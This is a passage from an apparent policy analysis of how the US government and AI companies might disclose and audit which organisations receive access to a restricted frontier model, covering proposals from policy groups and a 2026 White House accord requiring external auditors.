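The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, wants the government to publish the criteria for choosing recipients rather than their names. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that NIST consult the directors of the NSA and CISA and then publish the qualifications for a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does. This would help a bank decide whether to apply. But outsiders would need to see at least some of the names to tell whether officials followed the criteria.

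Liu also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres do not depend on AI developers for money, which is an advantage. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate them, so they would find it harder to resist pressure from the NSA than from a company.

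De Mooy wants more information made public. She accepts that some technical detail must stay secret, and notes that export rules have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with classified methods of assessment. She asks for yearly unclassified statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided, and for summary reports to Congress. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could force lawmakers to reconsider the scheme. Her statistics would count models, not recipients, but adding a line for each type of recipient would take little extra work.

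The Center for American Progress wants compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto whenever a president restricts a model. These checks would have applied to the June export controls, but they would not apply if an agency quietly received a model that no order had restricted.

### Would the accord's auditors see who has access?

Outside auditors may soon see more than Congress does. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and oversight by a committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI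 "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive called it only "a start".

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in early December to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline to finish. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that settled these dates, and one of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Defense Department. Officials whose own agencies use the models have little reason to press auditors for a list of the agencies that do.

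Under the accord, auditors assess whether a company's controls work. Those controls must address cyber and biological risks during deployment, and limiting Mythos to approved organisations is one way to reduce those risks. To test that limit properly, an auditor would compare the list of approved recipients with the accounts actually in use. In April, such a check might have caught the group using a contractor's access. But the accord does not specifically require this comparison, and a company could ask its auditor to concentrate on the model's behaviour instead.

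*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends the broader approach, in which auditors examine a whole organisation, including its information security, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions about safety. It also says the number of capable auditors would have to grow quickly, which will be hard to achieve by the end of the month.

Classified recipients would be the hardest to audit. An auditor without a clearance might not be allowed to know they existed. One with a clearance could learn that Anthropic had delivered a model, but not what the agency did with it, because Anthropic cannot see that either. Auditors report to the company's board, and the accord would not require a board that learned of a secret recipient to tell Congress. The companies are due to announce plans for their technical controls by 31 December, which may show whether any of them treats its choice of recipients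 as subject to audit.
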